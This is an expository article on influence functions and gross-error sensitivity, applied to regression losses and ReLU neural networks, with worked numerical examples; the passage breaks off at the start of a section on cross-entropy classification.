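# Influence functions and bounded influence in ReLU neural networks

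## What an influence function measures

An influence function is the rate at which a fitted quantity, such as an average or the weights of a neural network, changes as an infinitesimal share of the data moves to a chosen point. The idea belongs to robust statistics, which studies estimates that remain reliable when the data depart slightly from what was assumed, for instance because a few recorded values are wrong. To the accuracy of a linear approximation, a single bad example can do any amount of damage if the influence function is unbounded, while a bounded influence function limits the damage from a small share of bad data.

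The measure goes back to the statistician Frank Hampel, whose 1974 paper *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* described it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional" and used it to study how estimators behave near an assumed model. It is now usually called the influence function. *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* (Futami, Sato and Sugiyama, 2017) takes its definition from Huber and Ronchetti's textbook on robust statistics and applies it to neural networks. The measure is still taught. The *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) devotes one of its four topics to Hampel's theory and also covers newer work on data corrupted by an adversary.

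### An estimator as a function of a distribution

Hampel's derivative requires treating an estimator as a function of a distribution rather than of a list of numbers. Let G be the distribution of the data, and let T be a rule that takes a distribution and returns the fitted quantity, so that T(G) is the estimate. For the mean, T(G) is the expected value of a draw from G. We represent a sample of n points by its empirical distribution, which puts a mass of 1/n on each observed point, and applying T to that distribution gives the sample average. We can then alter a distribution by as small a share as we like, whereas the smallest possible change to a sample of fifty is one point in fifty.

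Now choose a point z, write Δ_z for the distribution that puts all its mass on z, and mix it with G:

G_ε = (1 − ε)G + εΔ_z

A draw from this contaminated distribution comes from G with probability 1 − ε and equals z with probability ε. The influence function of T at G is the derivative of the estimate with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0:

IF(z; T, G) = lim (ε → 0) [T(G_ε) − T(G)] / ε

With T and G fixed, the influence function assigns a value to each point z where contamination could occur. If the influence at z is 3, placing 1% of the mass there shifts the estimate by about 0.03. This figure is approximate because a derivative gives only the linear part of the response, which is what "to first order" means.

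### The mean and the median

If μ is the mean of G, then the mean of the contaminated distribution is (1 − ε)μ + εz, which equals μ + ε(z − μ). The influence function of the mean is therefore z − μ, and its magnitude grows without limit as z moves away from μ.

The mean also shows how the derivative relates to a real sample. Take n points with average m and add a point at z. The new average is (nm + z)/(n + 1), so the mean shifts by (z − m)/(n + 1). The added point makes up a share ε = 1/(n + 1) of the enlarged sample, and the shift is exactly ε times the influence because the mean is linear in the distribution. Ronchetti's *Introduction to Robust Statistics* starts from the same finite calculation and multiplies the shift by the size of the enlarged sample to get the sensitivity curve, which approaches the influence function as the sample grows.

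Suppose 99 temperature readings average 20 degrees, and someone enters the hundredth, 20.00, without its decimal point, as 2,000. The average rises by 1,980/100 = 19.8 degrees, to 39.8. If they had entered 200,000 instead, the average would have risen by nearly 2,000 degrees. The larger the error, the more the average moves, without limit.

The median behaves differently. Let G be the standard normal distribution, whose median is 0, and put a share ε of contamination at some z above 0. The new median q has half the mass below it. For small ε, the contamination lies above q, so all the mass below q comes from the original distribution and (1 − ε)Φ(q) = 1/2, where Φ(q) is the share of a standard normal distribution below q. To first order, Φ(q) must rise from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε/2. The normal density at 0 is about 0.399, so Φ rises by about 0.399 per unit of q near 0, which gives q ≈ ε/(2 × 0.399),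 or about 1.25ε. The influence is therefore about 1.25 for every z above 0 and, by symmetry, about −1.25 for every z below 0.

The result does not depend on how far z is from the centre. With 1% contamination at z, the median of a standard normal distribution moves by about 0.013 whether z is 5 or 1,000. The mean moves by 0.05 when z is 5 and by 10 when z is 1,000.

This protection makes the median less precise than the mean when the data are normal and clean. Ronchetti puts the median's efficiency at 64% of the mean's, so the median needs roughly 1.6 times as many observations to reach the same precision.

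### Gross-error sensitivity and the choice of the worst case

An influence function is a whole curve, and to compare estimators it helps to have one number. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest size that the influence function reaches over all the points where contamination could be:

gross-error sensitivity = sup_z |IF(z; T, G)|

The supremum (sup) of a set of values is their least upper bound, or infinity if they have no upper bound. The gross-error sensitivity is infinite for the mean when z ranges over the whole real line, and about 1.25 for the median of a standard normal distribution. An estimator with a finite gross-error sensitivity has bounded influence. Genton and Rousseeuw (1995) call such an estimator B-robust in *The change-of-variance function of M-estimators of scale under general contamination*.

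Whether an influence function is bounded depends on the set of permitted points. If z is a percentage, and the software rejects anything below 0 or above 100, the influence of z on the mean cannot exceed 100 in size, so even the mean has bounded influence over that set. We therefore learn little from a claim that a method has bounded influence unless we know the set over which the supremum is taken. A finite bound may also be too large to be much use in practice.

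The worst point matters because averaging over G does not show how data from elsewhere would affect the estimate. The average influence over G is always zero, since positive and negative influences cancel. The average squared influence, divided by the sample size, gives the variance of the estimate in large samples, but this describes only the ordinary sampling noise of data from G. For the median of a standard normal distribution, the squared influence is about 1.57 at practically every point, while for the mean it averages 1. The ratio, 1/1.57, is the 64% efficiency above.

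Bad data usually come from a different process than the rest of the data. In a 1973 survey, Hampel gave as examples of gross errors measurement blunders, wrong decimal points, copying errors and accidentally measuring a member of a different population. There is seldom much reason to trust a probability distribution for such mistakes, so a guarantee based on averaging over one would be only as good as the guess at the distribution. The case for using the supremum is stronger if somebody corrupts the data on purpose. An attacker who can insert one training example and knows the fitting procedure will look for the z with the greatest effect, so an average over points the attacker has no reason to choose offers no protection.

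The supremum also bounds the effect of contamination spread over several locations. For a contaminating share ε with any distribution H, Ronchetti gives the first-order shift of the estimate as ε times the average of the influence function over H. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so to first order, spreading the contamination shifts the estimate no more than concentrating it at the worst location. The greatest shift that a share ε can cause is therefore approximately ε times the gross-error sensitivity.

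For the median of a standard normal distribution, the influence function's approximation can be checked against the exact answer from the equation for q above. With 10% contamination, the largest possible shift is 0.140, and the approximation gives 0.125. With 30%, the largest possible shift is 0.57, and the approximation is considerably too low at 0.38. At 50%, contamination can shift the median by any amount, and the smallest share that can do this is the median's breakdown point. The breakdown point can't be inferred from the median's gross-error sensitivity of 1.25. The influence function describes the effect of small shares of contamination, so a small gross-error sensitivity is not evidence about the effect of large ones.

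### Estimators that minimise a loss

We can calculate the mean and the median under contamination directly. We generally can't do this for a neural network, because there is no formula for its trained weights in terms of the data. But there is a formula for the derivative of the weights with respect to the amount of contamination, if the weights minimise an average loss.

Let θ be the weights and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on a data point z, which is large when the model fits the point badly. The estimate θ̂ = T(G) is the value of θ with the smallest average loss over G. The gradient ∇ℓ is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, and it measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it measures how the gradient changes as the weights change, which is how sharply the loss curves. Let H be the Hessian of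 the average loss over G at θ̂.

At a smooth minimum the average gradient is zero. The same has to hold for the weights θ_ε that minimise the average loss over the contaminated distribution:

(1 − ε) E_G[∇ℓ(Z, θ_ε)] + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0

where E_G denotes the average over draws Z from G. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε = 0. Reducing the weight on G contributes minus the average gradient at θ̂, which is zero. The movement of the weights contributes H times the rate at which they move, and that rate is the influence function. The contamination contributes the gradient at z. What remains is H × IF(z) + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, and so

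IF(z; T, G) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

that is, minus the inverse Hessian times the loss gradient at z. Ronchetti states an equivalent result for M-estimators, the class of estimators that solve an equation of this averaged kind, with a score function in the place of minus the gradient.

In the formula, the gradient at z measures how strongly the new point pulls on the fitted weights, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the average loss is sharply curved and large where it is nearly flat. The Hessian depends on G and the fitted weights but not on z. So long as it is invertible, the influence is therefore bounded over a set of points exactly when the loss gradient at the fitted weights is bounded over that set. This lets us determine whether an estimator has bounded influence by checking the gradient, without refitting anything.

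Both earlier results follow from the formula. The mean minimises the loss (z − θ)²/2, whose gradient is −(z − θ) and whose second derivative is 1, so the formula gives z − μ. The median minimises |z − θ|, whose gradient is −1 for z above θ and +1 for z below. This loss has a kink at z = θ and no curvature elsewhere, so H has to be the derivative of the averaged gradient, which is smooth if G has a density. This derivative is twice the density at the median, or about 0.80 for the standard normal, and dividing 1 by it gives 1.25.

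The formula also applies to the compromise that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Huber's loss is quadratic for errors up to a cut-off c and linear beyond it, so its gradient never exceeds c in size. Ronchetti gives the efficiency at the normal distribution as 95% for c = 1.345. With that cut-off, H is the share of a standard normal distribution within 1.345 of its centre, about 0.82, and the gross-error sensitivity is 1.345/0.82, or about 1.64. Huber's estimator has a somewhat larger worst-case influence than the median but recovers most of the precision that the median loses. Bounding influence therefore need not sacrifice much precision, at least in a problem as simple as locating the centre of a distribution.

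### The smallest ReLU network

In a neural network for regression, a training example is a pair z = (x, y) of an input and a target output, and the network computes a prediction f(x) for y. A ReLU network is one whose hidden units output max(0, input), the name being short for rectified linear unit. With a single number as input and one hidden unit, such a network is

f(x) = v · max(0, wx + b) + a

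and θ consists of the four numbers w, b, v and a. Where wx + b is negative the hidden unit outputs zero and the prediction is the constant a. Where it is positive the prediction follows a straight line of slope vw. With w = 1, b = −1, v = 2 and a = 3, for instance, the prediction is 3 for every x up to 1 and then climbs by 2 for each unit of x, so that f(4) = 9. Note that the line never levels off again, however large x becomes.

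Larger networks repeat this construction. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) defines a network in which each hidden layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (biases), and passes the result through an activation function such as ReLU. The output layer takes a weighted sum and adds a constant. The usual way to train such a network is to minimise the mean squared error, the average of (y − f(x))² over the training examples. Ghosh and Jana describe this method as severely unstable under even a small amount of contamination. Minimising the same loss gives the mean when the model is a single constant instead of a more flexible network.

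The formula can't be applied directly even to the one-unit network. If we double w and b and halve v, every prediction stays the same. The average loss is therefore flat along a path through the space of weights, so its Hessian has no inverse. If the unit switches on towards the right, we can fix w at 1 and treat only b, v and a as free. Ghosh and Jana allow for such redundancies in general by assuming that the network's function determines its weights up to a known group of symmetries.

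When θ has several components, the influence function is a vector, and its size is the vector's length. Measuring length by the Euclidean norm or by the largest component in absolute value gives different values for the gross-error sensitivity, but both are finite or both are infinite.

The contaminating point now has two coordinates, x and y, and either can be an outlier. Futami and colleagues call an example an input outlier if its x does not follow the distribution of the genuine inputs, and an output outlier if its y does not follow the distribution of genuine outputs for that x. In practice, an input outlier lies far from the other inputs, and an output outlier has a target far from what its input would suggest. Suppose that the genuine inputs lie between 0 and 5 and that the network above describes the genuine data well. The pair (4, 900) is then an output outlier because its input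 is ordinary but its target should be near 9. The pair (400, 801) is an input outlier, although its target exactly matches the network's prediction. The pair (400, 9) is both. Input outliers receive separate attention because an example can have leverage, which means that the position of its input enables it to move the fit.

Futami and colleagues examine whether the influence function stays bounded as the outlying input grows without limit, and separately as the outlying output does. In classification, the target is one of a few class labels, so only the input can grow without limit. In regression both can, and the broadest version of the gross-error sensitivity takes the supremum over every pair (x, y) of real numbers, including pairs where both are large in magnitude.

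## Bounded in the output, in the input, or in both together

How far an example can move a fit depends on how badly the model predicts its target and on how strongly the prediction there responds to the weights. Linear regression shows the two separately. Take a line through the origin, f(x) = θx, and write r = y − θx for the residual, the amount by which the target exceeds the prediction. Suppose we choose the slope θ to minimise the average of some loss ρ(r), and write ψ(r) for the derivative of ρ. If θ rises by a small amount, the residual falls by x times that amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is −ψ(r) · x. Minus the inverse Hessian times this gradient gives the influence function:

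IF(x, y) = ψ(y − θx) · x / H

where the Hessian H is here a single positive number.

The example's pull on the slope is the product ψ(r) · x. We call ψ(r) the residual factor because it depends only on the prediction error. The gradient factor is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weight, which is x for this line. For squared error, ρ(r) = r²/2, so the residual factor is r and the pull is (y − θx)x. Futami and colleagues write an example's pull on a neural network as the same kind of product, with the derivative of the network's output in place of x.

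Leverage comes from the gradient factor. Raising the slope by 0.1 changes the prediction by 1 at x = 10 and by 0.05 at x = 0.5, so a given residual pulls on the slope twenty times as hard at x = 10 as at x = 0.5, and not at all at x = 0.

### Three claims about boundedness

A statement that a regression method has bounded influence could mean any of the following:

- Bounded in the output: for each fixed x, sup_y |IF(x, y)| is finite.
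- Bounded in the input: for each fixed y, sup_x |IF(x, y)| is finite.
- Bounded over all pairs: sup_(x, y) |IF(x, y)| is finite.

An influence function that is bounded over all pairs (x, y) is also bounded in x for each fixed y and in y for each fixed x. Those two conditions together don't imply the first. With several robust losses, the size of the influence has a finite maximum whenever x or y is held fixed, but it grows without limit along a diagonal where both change together.

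### What the choice of loss can bound

The residual factor never exceeds a fixed size for absolute error, or for Huber's loss with the usual cut-off of 1.345. For the Student-t loss and Gaussian β-weighting, it is redescending, which means it returns to zero as the error grows. The Student-t loss comes from assuming that the noise follows a Student-t distribution, which produces large errors more often than the normal distribution, with the degrees of freedom (ν) setting how often. Gaussian β-weighting comes from the β-divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. Fitting with this measure gives improbable examples little weight.

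The table uses a noise scale of 1 and a fitted slope of 2. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales ψ and H equally and leaves the influence unchanged, so only the shape of each factor matters.

| Loss | Residual factor | Pull as y grows, x fixed | Pull as x grows, y fixed | Over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | r | unbounded | unbounded, like x² | unbounded |
| Absolute error | sign of r | bounded | unbounded, like x | unbounded |
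| Huber | r, held within ±1.345 | bounded | unbounded, like x | unbounded |
| Student-t | r/(ν + r²) | bounded, returns to 0 | bounded, tends to 1/2 in size | unbounded |
| Gaussian β-weighting | r · exp(−βr²/2) | bounded, returns to 0 | bounded, returns to 0 | unbounded |

When x is fixed, the gradient factor is constant, so the pull is bounded in y whenever the residual factor is bounded. The residual factor is bounded for every loss in the table except squared error. But the bound on the pull is |x| times the largest value of the residual factor, so it grows as the input moves farther from zero.

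When x grows and y stays fixed, the gradient factor grows, and so does the residual, in proportion to x, because the prediction is 2x. With squared error, the product of the two factors grows roughly as x². With absolute error or Huber's loss, the residual factor stops growing but the gradient factor doesn't. The Student-t factor falls like 1/r, which offsets the growth of x, so the product approaches a constant. The exponential in the β-weighting falls much faster, so the pull goes to zero. At β = 0.1 and y = 0, the size of the pull peaks at about 3.7, near x = 2.2.

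Futami and colleagues derive both limits and argue that the remaining Student-t pull is small enough to ignore in practice. But the pull tends to 1 divided by the slope, which is 100 for a slope of 0.01, so we can't assume it is small.

The limits also depend on the prediction diverging as the input does. If the slope is zero, the residual stays at y whatever the value of x, and the pull grows like x for every loss in the table (unless y is also zero). A model with several inputs has the same problem even when no slope is zero. Suppose the slopes are 2 and 1, and the input is (t, −2t). The prediction is 2t − 2t = 0 for every t, so the residual stays constant as the input diverges. The pull is therefore unbounded in the input along this direction for all five losses, again unless y is zero.

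For the third claim, we may choose x and y together. If we place the point at y = 2x + 1, the residual is 1 at every x, and the pull is ψ(1) · x, which grows without limit as x increases. With β-weighting at β = 0.1, ψ(1) is about 0.95, so the pull is 9.5 at x = 10 and 950 at x = 1,000. The weighting barely reduces the pull here because it discounts improbable targets, and a residual of 1 is ordinary. The same argument applies to any useful loss that depends only on the residual, since it needs just one residual c at which ψ(c) is not zero.

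This is the diagonal ridge. The largest pull over all x is 3.7 for y = 0, about 195 for y = 200, and about 1,920 for y = 2,000. Each of these maxima is finite, but no single bound holds for every y.

Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, similarly distinguishes contaminated responses, which a loss with a bounded gradient may handle, from contaminated inputs, which need a redescending gradient because of leverage. A redescending gradient helps when the outlying input also produces a large residual, but it has no effect on a distant point that lies close to the fitted line.

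### Weighting the input as well

To bound the pull over all pairs, we have to limit the gradient factor too. Statisticians worked out how to do this for linear regression in the 1970s and early 1980s, under the name of bounded-influence regression. Wiens (1996), in *Asymptotics of generalized M-estimation of regression and scale with fixed carriers*, puts the two main proposals into one formula, which gives the pull of an example as

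w(x) · ψ(r / v(x)) · x

where w and v are weights that depend on the input. Setting v to 1 gives the Mallows type, and setting v equal to w gives the Schweppe type, which Wiens traces to a 1971 paper by Merrill and Schweppe. With both weights equal to 1 the formula returns to Huber's estimator.

Let w(x) be 1 when |x| ≤ 2 and 2/|x| otherwise, so that w(x) · |x| never exceeds 2. Combined with Huber's residual factor, either weighted method then limits the size of the pull to 2 × 1.345 = 2.69 for every pair. For example, when the slope is 2, the point (10, 0) has a residual of −20 and a weight of 0.2. Its pull is −200 with squared error, −13.45 with Huber's loss, and −2.69 with either weighted method.

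Mallows and Schweppe weights treat distant points that fit well differently. At (10, 20.1) the residual is 0.1, and the unweighted pull is 1. The Mallows type multiplies this pull by 0.2 because the input is far out, whatever the residual. The Schweppe type first divides the residual by the weight, giving 0.5, which is below the cut-off, so the pull is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, the same as in least squares. A correct observation at x = 10 carries as much information about the slope as 100 observations at x = 1. The Mallows type discards much of this information, while the Schweppe type keeps it as long as the residual is small.

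Krasker (1980), in *Estimation in Linear Regression Models with Disparate Data Points*, presented an estimator with limited sensitivity to erroneous data and established an efficiency property for it. Krasker and Welsch (1982) then proposed an estimator that limits the influence of any small subset of the data and satisfies a first-order condition that is necessary, but not sufficient, for being the most efficient under that limit. The routine *G02HDF* in NAG's commercial numerical library performs bounded-influence regression, and NAG classes the Krasker–Welsch weights as Schweppe type.

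Krasker (1980) argues in *Some Comments on the Papers by Welsch and Hill* that an analyst who finds an influential point doesn't know what to do with it unless it turns out to be an error. Keeping the point may bias the fit, and deleting it may discard the most informative observation in the data. A bounded-influence estimator avoids this choice by keeping the point and limiting its effect.

Input weights require a measure of how far out an input lies. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, use the leverage h. For a line through the origin, h is the point's squared input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs. It lies between 0 and 1, and they call an observation a leverage point if its h is more than twice the average. As h approaches 1, the fitted line passes closer and closer to that point.

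Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, applied the weights to a model of house prices in 506 census tracts in and around Boston. For each tract, he measured how far its fitted value moved when he deleted the tract, in units of that value's standard error. One tract in Charlestown had a leverage of 0.295, against a threshold of 0.055, and scored 1.655 under least squares. It does not appear in his list of tracts with large residuals, so a check of the residuals would have missed it. Huber's loss with the cut-off of 1.345 reduced its score only to 1.20, as we would expect if the tract's influence came mainly from the gradient factor. Welsch then gave each tract a weight that fell as its least-squares score rose, which takes account of both leverage and residual, and the Charlestown tract's score dropped to 0.13.

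The weights did not control every tract equally well. The largest remaining score was 0.753, for a tract that none of Welsch's other diagnostics had picked out. He had taken only the first step of an iterative procedure, and he notes that further steps would come closer to a chosen bound.

When the inputs contain no outliers, weighting seems to reduce accuracy very little. Wiens simulated 1,000 samples with inputs between −½ and ½, where a fifth of the errors had five times the usual standard deviation, and used the square root of 1 − h as the weight. With 20 evenly spaced inputs, the mean squared error of the fitted line, multiplied by the sample size, was 5.62 for Huber's estimator, 5.62 for the Mallows type and 5.59 for the Schweppe type. Because these samples had no input outliers, the results don't show how much weighting helps when outliers are present.

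Statisticians disagreed about which errors bounded-influence regression was for. Huber had remarked that it is not concerned with gross errors in the explanatory variables. Krasker and Welsch (1983), in *Comment*, were surprised by this and pointed out that Huber's own framework allowed gross errors in y and assumed the x's to be free of them. The distinction matters little for the bound, because a supremum over all input-target pairs covers both kinds of error. The pair (10, 0), for example, could be a correct input of 10 with a miscopied target, or a correct target of 0 with a miscopied input.

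### One added point among a hundred

An influence function can be unbounded even when adding a whole data point causes only a bounded change. We can compare the two exactly for least squares. Suppose 100 clean points have squared inputs that sum to 100, and the least-squares line through the origin has slope 2. The average squared input is 1, so H = 1 and the influence of a point (x, y) is x(y − 2x).

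We now add the point (10, 0). Its influence is 10 × (−20) = −200 and its share of the enlarged sample is 1/101, so the influence function predicts a change in the slope of −1.98. The exact least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squared inputs. The clean points contribute 200 and 100 to these sums, and the new point contributes 0 and 100. The new slope is therefore 200/200 = 1, a change of −1, which is about half the predicted change.

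The same calculation for any added point gives

- predicted change: x(y − 2x) / 101
- exact change: x(y − 2x) / (100 + x²)

Only the denominators differ. The influence function uses the curvature of the clean data and leaves out the curvature that the new point adds. This added curvature is negligible when the new point is near the other inputs and dominant when it is far away. The results below are for points with y = 0.

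| Input x of the added point | Predicted change in slope | Exact change | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1.98 |
| 3 | −0.18 | −0.17 | 1.83 |
| 10 | −1.98 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | −198 | −1.98 | 0.02 |

The prediction grows like x², while the true slope only falls towards 0. The distant point forces the line to pass close to it, and a line through the origin that passes close to (100, 0) is nearly flat. Once the line is that close, the point's residual is small, so it has little further effect on the slope.

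We can see this by adding the point (10, 0) with a weight w that rises from 0 to 1. The slope is 2/(1 + w). It changes at a rate of −2 when w = 0 and −0.5 when w = 1, and the total change is −1. Welsch and Kuh derive the rates at both ends for regression in general, but they prefer to report the effect of deleting the point, partly because it is a compromise between the two rates.

If x stays at 10 and the target y grows instead, the new slope is exactly 1 + y/20, which is 101 at y = 2,000 and increases without bound. The influence function still overstates the change by a factor of about two, but it correctly predicts that the change is unbounded. Someone who controls both x and y for one point can bring the least-squares slope as close as they like to any value k by placing the point at (x, kx) with x large enough.

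An infinite gross-error sensitivity thus means that for any rate, there is a point at which a small enough share of contamination moves the fit faster than that rate. How small the share must be depends on the point. In this example it must be small compared with 1/x², so at x = 1,000 the approximation holds only for shares well below one in a million. A single point in a sample of 101 is far too large a share.

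The points on the ridge at y = 2x + 1 are harmless here. At (1000, 2001), the influence function for squared error predicts that one added point will raise the slope by 9.9. But a slope of 2.001 is enough to fit the point exactly, so the true change is just under 0.001.

Losses with infinite gross-error sensitivity can also differ greatly in how much damage one point can do. Suppose we use Huber's loss to fit the slope to 100 clean points, which all have input 1 or −1 and lie exactly on the line of slope 2, plus one added point at (200, 200k). At the minimum the pulls must cancel. The clean points can pull with a combined strength of at most 100 × 1.345 = 134.5, so the residual factor of the added point can't exceed 134.5/200, or about 0.67. The line must therefore pass within 0.67 of the added point, which puts the slope within 0.004 of k, and k can be any number.

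With β-weighting at β = 0.1, the slope with the lowest total loss stays within about 0.45 of 2 wherever we put the added point, although the influence function is unbounded over all pairs. The loss is (1 − exp(−βr²/2))/β, which never exceeds 10, so fitting the added point can lower the total loss by at most 10. Moving the slope by δ raises the loss on the clean points by 1000 × (1 − exp(−0.05δ²)), which passes 10 when δ reaches about 0.45. The protection comes from the bounded loss, which Werner also associates with contaminated inputs, but it applies only to the lowest minimum. When k is far from 2, the total loss has another minimum near k, and a fitting procedure that starts there can stay there.

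## Why ordinary training gives ReLU networks unbounded influence

For a line through the origin, the gradient factor is the input itself. In a ReLU network every weight has its own gradient factor, whose size depends on which hidden units the input switches on. A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the consequences:

f(x) = 2 + 1.5 · max(0, 1 + x)

In the earlier notation, f(x) = v · max(0, wx + b) + a, this network has w = 1, b = 1, v = 1.5 and a = 2. Ghosh and Jana use the same values in their worked examples.

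### One hidden unit

The unit is on for inputs above −1, where the derivative of the prediction is 1.5x with respect to w, 1.5 with respect to b, 1 + x with respect to v, and 1 with respect to a. For inputs below −1, the unit outputs zero, so a small change in w, b or v leaves the prediction at 2, and only the derivative with respect to a is still 1.

Squared error multiplies each of these derivatives by the residual y − f(x). If the target y is 2, the residual is −1.5(1 + x) wherever the unit is on, and the pull on the inner weight w is

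−1.5(1 + x) · 1.5x = −2.25x(1 + x)

The table gives the pull on all four weights when y = 2.

| Input x | Prediction | Pull on w | Pull on b | Pull on v | Pull on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −6 | −3 |
| 10 | 18.5 | −247.5 | −24.75 | −181.5 | −16.5 |
| 100 | 153.5 | −22,725 | −227.25 | −15,301.5 | −151.5 |

Between x = 10 and x = 100, the pull on w grows by a factor of about 92, because the residual and the gradient factor both grow roughly tenfold. If we remove the redundancy between w and v by holding w at 1, the pull on v still grows like the square of the distance, so the redundancy is not the cause.

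The pull on b and a grows more slowly, in proportion to the distance, because only the residual grows, but it is still unbounded. The gradient factor of a is 1, so the pull on a is the residual, which has no limit. Futami and colleagues' statement that the influence on biases is always bounded therefore cannot be right for regression with squared error.

An output outlier also has unlimited pull. At x = 10, the pull on w is 15(y − 18.5), which grows linearly with y. If the target instead stays one unit above the prediction as x grows, the pull on w is 1.5x, which gives the same diagonal ridge as in linear regression.

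At x = −10 the unit is off, and a target of 2 matches the prediction exactly. If the target is 9 instead, the residual is 7 and the loss gradient is nonzero only for a. The other weights can still change, because the inverse Hessian can turn a gradient on one weight into changes in several. Suppose half the genuine inputs lie below −1, the network fits the genuine data exactly, and w is held at 1. The influence on a is then 14, since only half the data resists the change. The influence on b is −14/1.5, or about −9.3, which keeps the predictions for inputs above −1 where they were. Both values are the same at x = −10 and at x = −10,000, so on this side the influence is bounded in the input, although not in the target.

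Werner points out that an outlier which switches a unit off at the start of training may later switch it on, because the other examples can change the sign of the unit's incoming weight. With a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, an outlier on either side can have unbounded influence. If that number is 0.01 and y is 2, the pull on w is −0.02 at x = −10 but −225 at x = −1,000.

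The derivatives above do not exist at x = −1, where the unit switches. Ghosh and Jana therefore replace max(0, s) with the smooth function log(1 + e^(ms))/m, derive the influence function for that network, and let m go to infinity, which turns the smooth function into the ReLU. (Their printed gradient for the ReLU case has a instead of v in the entry for b, which looks like a misprint because their sigmoid version has v.) They place 50 inputs evenly between −10 and 20 and corrupt one target at a time. With least squares, the influence is unbounded whether the hidden unit is a sigmoid or a ReLU.

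They also show how far this depends on squared error. Least squares is maximum likelihood under normally distributed noise, and other noise distributions lead to other losses. Among log-concave distributions, which include the normal, Laplace and logistic, maximum likelihood bounds the influence of a corrupted target on the weights only if the distribution's tails fall off exactly exponentially. Laplace noise, which leads to absolute error, and logistic noise both meet this condition. The normal distribution's tails fall too fast, so squared error rises too steeply for large errors.

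### Many layers

In a deeper network, let h₀ = x be the input, and let W_k and b_k be the weight matrix and biases of layer k. The total inputs to the units of that layer are

s_k = W_k h_(k−1) + b_k

and its outputs are h_k = max(0, s_k), unit by unit. After L hidden layers, the prediction is f(x) = W_(L+1) h_L + b_(L+1).

Consider the weight from unit j in one layer to unit i in the next. If we raise this weight slightly, the total input of unit i rises by the same amount times the output of unit j. The effect on the prediction is this rise times the derivative of the prediction with respect to unit i's total input. Collecting those derivatives for all the units of layer k in a vector B_k, we get

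∂f/∂W_k = B_k h_(k−1)ᵀ

which is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of B_k times the j-th entry of h_(k−1). *Proportionate gradient updates with PercentDelta* (2017) writes out the same kind of product for a network with four weight matrices. In *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015), the rule for a single weight is the input to the unit times the unit's effect on the output if the unit is active, and zero otherwise.

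We find B_k by working backwards from the output, where B_(L+1) = 1:

B_k = D_k W_(k+1)ᵀ B_(k+1)

Here D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The input x affects the backward term B_k only through these ones and zeros. If x changes without switching any unit on or off, B_k stays constant, and the activations h_(k−1) are a linear function of x plus a constant.

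Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe these regions. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many polytopes, and within each one its output is linear in the input plus a constant. They prove that if we start from any input and scale it outwards, we eventually enter one region and never leave it. Far enough out along any ray x = tu, therefore, every switch has reached its final position, and the activations are h_(k−1) = tp + q for some fixed vectors p and q. The gradient factor is then

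∂f/∂W_k = t · B_k pᵀ + B_k qᵀ

and it grows in proportion to the distance t unless B_k or p is zero.

For a fully connected network, we can tell from the predictions alone that this growth must occur. Within one region, f(x) equals B_kᵀ s_k plus a constant that comes from the later biases. Substituting for s_k gives

f(x) = B_kᵀ W_k h_(k−1) + c_k

with c_k constant. The first term on the right is the sum, over all the entries of W_k, of each weight times its own derivative. If the prediction diverges along a ray, this sum has to diverge at the same rate, and because the weights are fixed, the derivatives must grow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of ∂f/∂W_k (the square root of its sum of squares) is at least (|f(x)| − |c_k|) divided by the size of W_k.

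The gradient factor of every weight matrix therefore grows in proportion to the distance wherever the prediction diverges. With squared error and a fixed target, the residual grows at the same rate, so the loss gradient for every weight matrix grows like the square of the distance. Futami and colleagues work through the derivatives for one hidden layer and conclude only that the influence may diverge in deeper ReLU networks.

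As an example with two hidden layers, take

f(x) = 1 + 0.5 · max(0, 2 · max(0, 1 + x) − 3)

At x = 10 the prediction is 10.5. Its derivatives with respect to the inner, middle and outer weights (1, 2 and 0.5) are 10, 5.5 and 19. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 10, 11 and 9.5, which differ from the prediction by the constants c_k. At x = 100 the prediction is 100.5 and the derivatives are 100, 50.5 and 199. With y = 1, the pull on the inner weight, (y − prediction) × derivative, goes from −95 at x = 10 to −9,950 at x = 100.

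The pull can be unbounded even when the prediction levels off. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) outputs exactly 1 for every x above 1, but its derivative with respect to the first inner weight is x, so any target other than 1 gives a pull that grows in proportion to x. In a network with one hidden layer, such growth is unavoidable if some unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights. Far from the origin, that unit is on for half of all directions, and in those directions the gradient factor of its incoming weights grows without limit.

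Some networks with two hidden layers are exceptions. The function max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)) is tent-shaped and is nonzero only between −1 and 1. Outside that interval, the second-layer unit is off and the gradient is zero for all the weights before it, so distant inputs have bounded influence. However, an outlier in the output at x = 0 still has unbounded influence.

Hein and colleagues' description also covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU, and average and max pooling, so activations in these networks also grow at most linearly. The lower bound on every layer does not extend to residual networks, because a signal that skips a layer can make the prediction diverge without using that layer's weights.

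### Classification with cross-entropy

A classifier with two classes turns the network's output g(x) into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))) for class 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the label y is 0 or 1, the pull on the weights is

(y − p) · ∂g/∂θ

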